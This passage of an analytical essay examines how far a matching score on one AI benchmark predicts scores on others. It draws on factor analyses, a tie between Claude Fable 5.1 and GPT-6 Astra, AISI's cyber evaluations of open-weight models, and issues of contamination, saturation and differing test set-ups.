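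A large first factor makes a match on one benchmark more informative, but perhaps by less than these percentages suggest. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks. If we treat that as the correlation ρ in the normal model, a match on one benchmark leaves √(1 − 0.73²), or 68 per cent, of the original spread on the other.

Even a correlation of 0.73 is probably too high for two rival models released in the same year. Epoch AI warns that correlations between benchmarks tend to be higher when the models span a wide range of release dates, because models released far apart rank in the same order on almost any test. The correlation between chips' bandwidth and speed also weakened when the chips were similar in age.

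Krakauer's results by period fit this explanation. Among eight models released between March 2023 and March 2024, the average correlation between four benchmarks was 0.90, so a match on one benchmark would have removed more than half of the spread on another. Among four models released from September 2024 onwards, when developers began training models to reason at length before answering, the average correlation was 0.43, so a match would have removed only about 10 per cent of the spread. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish the decline.

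*Language Equality has a Price* (2026) also found weak agreement in a small comparison. It ranked five models by their performance in European languages and compared that order with their order on four other tests. The language ranking agreed with LMArena, a ranking based on people's votes, on eight of the ten pairs of models. It agreed with BrowseComp, a test of web research, on five of the ten, as you would expect from chance.

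### Two numbers from one score

The largest recent collection of benchmark scores suggests that a single score leaves out something important about a model. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, gathered 2,604 published scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which covers about 23 per cent of the possible pairs of model and benchmark. Two factors explained more than 90 per cent of the variation between models on the benchmarks they shared.

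In simplified form, this means that a model's score on a test is roughly

score = a·g + c·t

where g and t are two numbers describing the model, and a and c are the weights the test gives them. You can think of g as general ability and t as a tilt towards certain kinds of task. Suppose that two models tie on test 1, and that Δt is the difference between their tilts. A tie means that any difference in tilt is offset by a difference in general ability, so the gap on test 2 is

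gap = (c2 − c1·a2/a1)·Δt

This is zero if the models have the same tilt, or if the two tests weight g and t in the same proportion. Otherwise the models differ on test 2. If you don't know which model has the larger tilt, your median guess should still be that they score equally. If you know who made the models, you may know which way each one tilts.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos use the two-factor pattern to fill in missing scores, with a median error of 4.6 points. In a test on 27 newly released models, they used five known scores for each model and only data from before its release, and the median error was 4.83 points. The error falls sharply as the first few scores become known, so five scores predict the rest much better than one does.

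Their predictions ranked 92.1 per cent of model pairs correctly on a benchmark, but only with a five-point margin allowed on the true scores. That is accurate enough to separate a strong model from a weak one, but not to rank two models that are close.

### Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra

On 7 September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both had a score of 53 on version 4.3 of the Intelligence Index. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, calculates the index as a weighted average of eleven scores.

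The tie depends on the version of the index. OpenAI's announcement of the model, *GPT-6 Astra*, gives version 4.1.1 scores of 65.7 for Fable 5.1 and 61.2 for Astra. By version 4.3, after Artificial Analysis had changed several tests, that gap had disappeared. The choice of index therefore matters for the same reason as the choice of a reference machine for the brain.

Two models can also tie on an average while differing widely on its parts, as long as the differences cancel out. Astra leads Fable 5.1 on Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests work in a computer's command line, and on AutomationBench-AA, which tests business tasks across several applications. Fable 5.1 leads on AA-Briefcase and SciCode. The index also leaves out the cost of running the models, which is more than twice as high for Fable 5.1, at $7.63 per task compared with $3.26 for Astra.

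To judge which gaps are more than noise, we can treat each test's questions as a random sample from a larger set of similar questions. If the models score p1 and p2 on n questions, the standard error of the gap is about

√((p1(1 − p1) + p2(1 − p2))/n)

A gap of more than about two standard errors is unlikely to come from the choice of questions alone. The formula probably overstates the error, because both models answer the same questions and often miss the same ones. The table includes Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions. There are 2,500 of them, according to There's AI For That's *Humanity's Last Exam*.

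| Test | Fable 5.1 | Astra | Gap (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (2,500 questions) | 65.0% | 57.2% | 7.8 | 1.4 |
| AutomationBench-AA, tasks fully completed (657 tasks) | 32.1% | 41.6% | 9.5 | 2.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (66 tasks) | 52.0% | 59.1% | 7.1 | 8.6 |
| FrontierMath Erdős (68 problems) | 0 solved | 2 solved | 2.9 | Too few solved for the formula |

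Astra's lead on AutomationBench-AA is the best supported, because Artificial Analysis tested both models itself and OpenAI's table shows almost the same gap. Fable 5.1's lead on Humanity's Last Exam is far too large to come from the choice of questions, but its size is less certain, since Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that running a benchmark with different software can shift a score by more than five points. The gap on Terminal-Bench is small enough to be due to chance, and in OpenAI's table it is only 2.1 points.

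Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced a set of 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. Each model had one attempt at each problem, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. A pre-release version of Astra solved two and Fable 5.1 solved none. If each of the two successes had been equally likely to go to either model, Astra would have got both a quarter of the time, so the score alone is weak evidence of a difference between the models.

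Repeat attempts make it stronger. Epoch AI reports that Astra solved one of the two problems in all six of its attempts and the other in all four, and that no solution cost more than $271. We can leave out one success on each problem, because those successes drew our attention to the problems, which leaves five out of five and three out of three. Laplace's rule of succession estimates the chance of another success after s successes in n trials as (s + 1)/(n + 2), which gives 6/7 and 4/5. A model as reliable as Astra would then fail both problems about 3 per cent of the time.

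Astra is therefore probably better at those two problems. But Epoch AI didn't give Fable 5.1 repeat attempts, and neither model solved any of the other 66 problems in the scored run. The result doesn't show how far apart they are in research mathematics generally.

A guess of parity would have been only moderately accurate for this pair. OpenAI's table lists both models on 15 capability scores, not counting indices. The median gap is 6.1 points, and only six of the gaps are five points or less. Astra leads on 14 of the 15, which is surprising for two models that tied on a broad index. A likely reason is that OpenAI chose which tests to publish. If your information about a model comes from its developer, the model's other scores will probably be less favourable.

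Knowing the developer also helps you predict which subjects a model will be better or worse at. In May 2026, before either model came out, Epoch AI's *Claude overperforms at software engineering and underperforms at math* (2026) described this tilt in most generations of Claude, so you could have predicted that Fable 5.1 would do relatively well at software and relatively badly at mathematics. Epoch AI's *AI in math* later put Astra slightly ahead overall, at 166 to 164, and gave it a record 170 for mathematics. It put Fable 5.1 ahead for software engineering, at 167 to 164. Once you know about the tilt, Christiano's condition of ignorance no longer holds, and parity is no longer the best median guess for either subject.

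Epoch AI describes two possible reasons that benchmark scores are correlated. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability drives performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, each ability takes separate work, and scores rise together because developers work to improve all of them. Epoch AI regards the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world. If that is right, two models that tie on one test can be expected to score similarly on another only to the extent that their developers put similar effort into both.

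### Open-weight models and cyber tasks

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) took a more cautious approach to a similar problem in July 2026. For *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two Chinese models that anyone can download and run, and found that their cyber abilities were similar to those of leading closed models released four to seven months earlier. But AISI had tested only cyber capabilities, and it warned that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn".

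Its own results give the warning some support. On 70 short cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier. AISI also ran a simulated attack on a company network, with 32 steps that it estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In that attack, GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stalled, finishing level with the older Claude Opus 4.5. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5 on the short tasks but fell below the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.5 in the simulated attack.

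A match on short tasks therefore didn't carry over to a long task, even within the same field. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because it had fewer of them. It also can't tell whether the models stalled because they lacked cyber skill or because they didn't persist with a long plan.

Taken literally, AISI's warning is too strong. The correlation studies give you reason to expect that a model several months behind on cyber tasks is also behind on most others. If you knew only how far GLM-5.2 trails on cyber tasks, four to seven months would be a sensible median guess for its lag in mathematics. The warning is better read as advice not to be too confident in such guesses. Most of the scores that Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected are for mathematics, coding, agentic tasks and general knowledge, so the small prediction errors they found may not apply to cyber attacks.

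A later case shows the risk of the reverse inference, from general ability to cyber ability. Artificial Analysis ranked the Chinese model Kimi K3 as one of the two best open-weight models, with an index score of at least 42, within five points of the 47 it gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. But according to The Decoder, AISI and its American counterpart found that Kimi K3 trailed the leading US models by a wide margin on offensive cyber tasks. AISI's caution suits its audience, because people planning defences need to know how wrong the median guess could be.

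### Familiar tests, high scores and different set-ups

Some matching scores are misleading because developers have trained their models for the test. Chip makers have a similar reason to design for the benchmarks used to rank their chips. A model's training data can also include the answers. To make this less likely, Artificial Analysis gives 45 per cent of its index's weight to tests with private questions or answers.

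OpenAI worried that models might have memorised the flaws in ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Astra scored 100 per cent and GPT-5.6 Sol 78.5 per cent. OpenAI then built a version from flaws of the previous three months, on which Astra scored 39.0 per cent and Sol 5.5 per cent. The newer flaws may be harder to exploit, so the drop doesn't prove that either model had memorised the older ones. But Sol's score fell from about four-fifths of Astra's to about a seventh, which you could not have predicted from the original test.

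The Erdős problems will become a less reliable test in the same way. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) lists 17 of the 68 as solved by late October 2026, and future models may learn the published proofs in training. Epoch AI's remedy is to compare models only on problems that were still unsolved when the models' training data ended.

High scores also make models look more alike than they are. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models scored 94.8 and 94.9 per cent on MaScQA, an older materials-science test, but were 18.7 points apart on its own, harder test. In OpenAI's table, Fable 5.1 and Claude Opus 5 both score 93.7 per cent on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, but on Terminal-Bench Science, which tests practical scientific work, Fable 5.1 scores 52.6 per cent and Opus 5 scores 30.0.

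Five models in the table have scores on both GPQA Diamond and Terminal-Bench Science, which makes ten pairs. The median gap on Terminal-Bench Science is 26.4 points across all ten pairs and 22.6 points across the five pairs with the closest GPQA Diamond scores. Matching models on a nearly saturated test therefore hardly improves the guess, at least in this small sample.

A partial solution is to compare error rates. Zeng and Papailiopoulos convert each score p to log(p/(1 − p)), which stretches the scale near 0 and 100 per cent. On that scale, going from 98 to 99 per cent, which halves the errors, counts as much as going from 50 to about 67 per cent. This helps only when a test has enough questions to measure such small error rates, and it can't correct for mistakes in the answer key.

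Finally, the two scores may come from different set-ups. OpenAI reports a score of 99.9 per cent for Astra on ARC-AGI-3, where a model must work out how to act in unfamiliar interactive environments. According to a footnote, OpenAI ran the test through its own harness, the software connecting a model to a test, and changed two settings. OpenAI says the changes were made to better match real-world performance and don't specifically target ARC-AGI-3.

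The same table gives Opus 5 only 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3, but OpenAI describes the changed settings only for Astra. If the two models ran with different settings, that could explain part of the gap. Different settings could also make a match between two models misleading. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that rerunning a test can change a score by one to three points even when the prompts are identical. Any inference from a match therefore requires checking that both models took the same test in the same way.

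### Comparing a model with a person

People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. Krakauer says that a general factor, the first component, typically explains 40 to 60 per cent of the variance in human test scores and also predicts education and job performance. An employer who sees a good exam result can therefore reasonably expect some ability at related work.

The corresponding factor in AI models is often larger, but this doesn't justify the same inference from a model's exam result. Correlations among people or among models describe differences within each group, not how a model differs from a person. In the normal model, you can't work out m1 and m2, the gaps to expect between the groups on each test, from the correlations within each group, even if those are high.

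Those gaps can point in opposite directions. In OpenAI's table, Opus 5 scored 73.2 per cent on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems that very few people could solve. It scored only 30.2 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. In OpenAI's announcement, Greg Kamradt of the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs that benchmark, describes Astra's near-perfect result on it as effectively level with people, so Opus 5 was far behind them. Someone who matched Opus 5 with a mathematician on FrontierMath and expected the two to be level on ARC-AGI-3 would have been badly wrong.

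Such gaps can also close quickly. Kamradt says that Astra took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of ARC-AGI-3's levels. That removes one known difference between models and people, but it doesn't show that abilities now correlate in models as they do in people.

The tests that best reveal a model's weaknesses may be ones nobody would think to give a person. The *ADELE technical blog*, which discusses how to evaluate AI models, compares this to children and adults needing different tests. Psychologists took decades to assemble tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and covering the abilities of AI may require a different set.

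An exam designed for people can also leave out abilities that nearly everyone who passes it has, such as following a rule throughout a long task. For a model, those abilities need separate tests. On AutomationBench-AA, Astra fully completed 41.6 per cent of tasks, meaning it met every objective without breaking any of the rules it was given. An employer choosing between Astra and a person with the same exam score would learn more by giving both a sample of the work.
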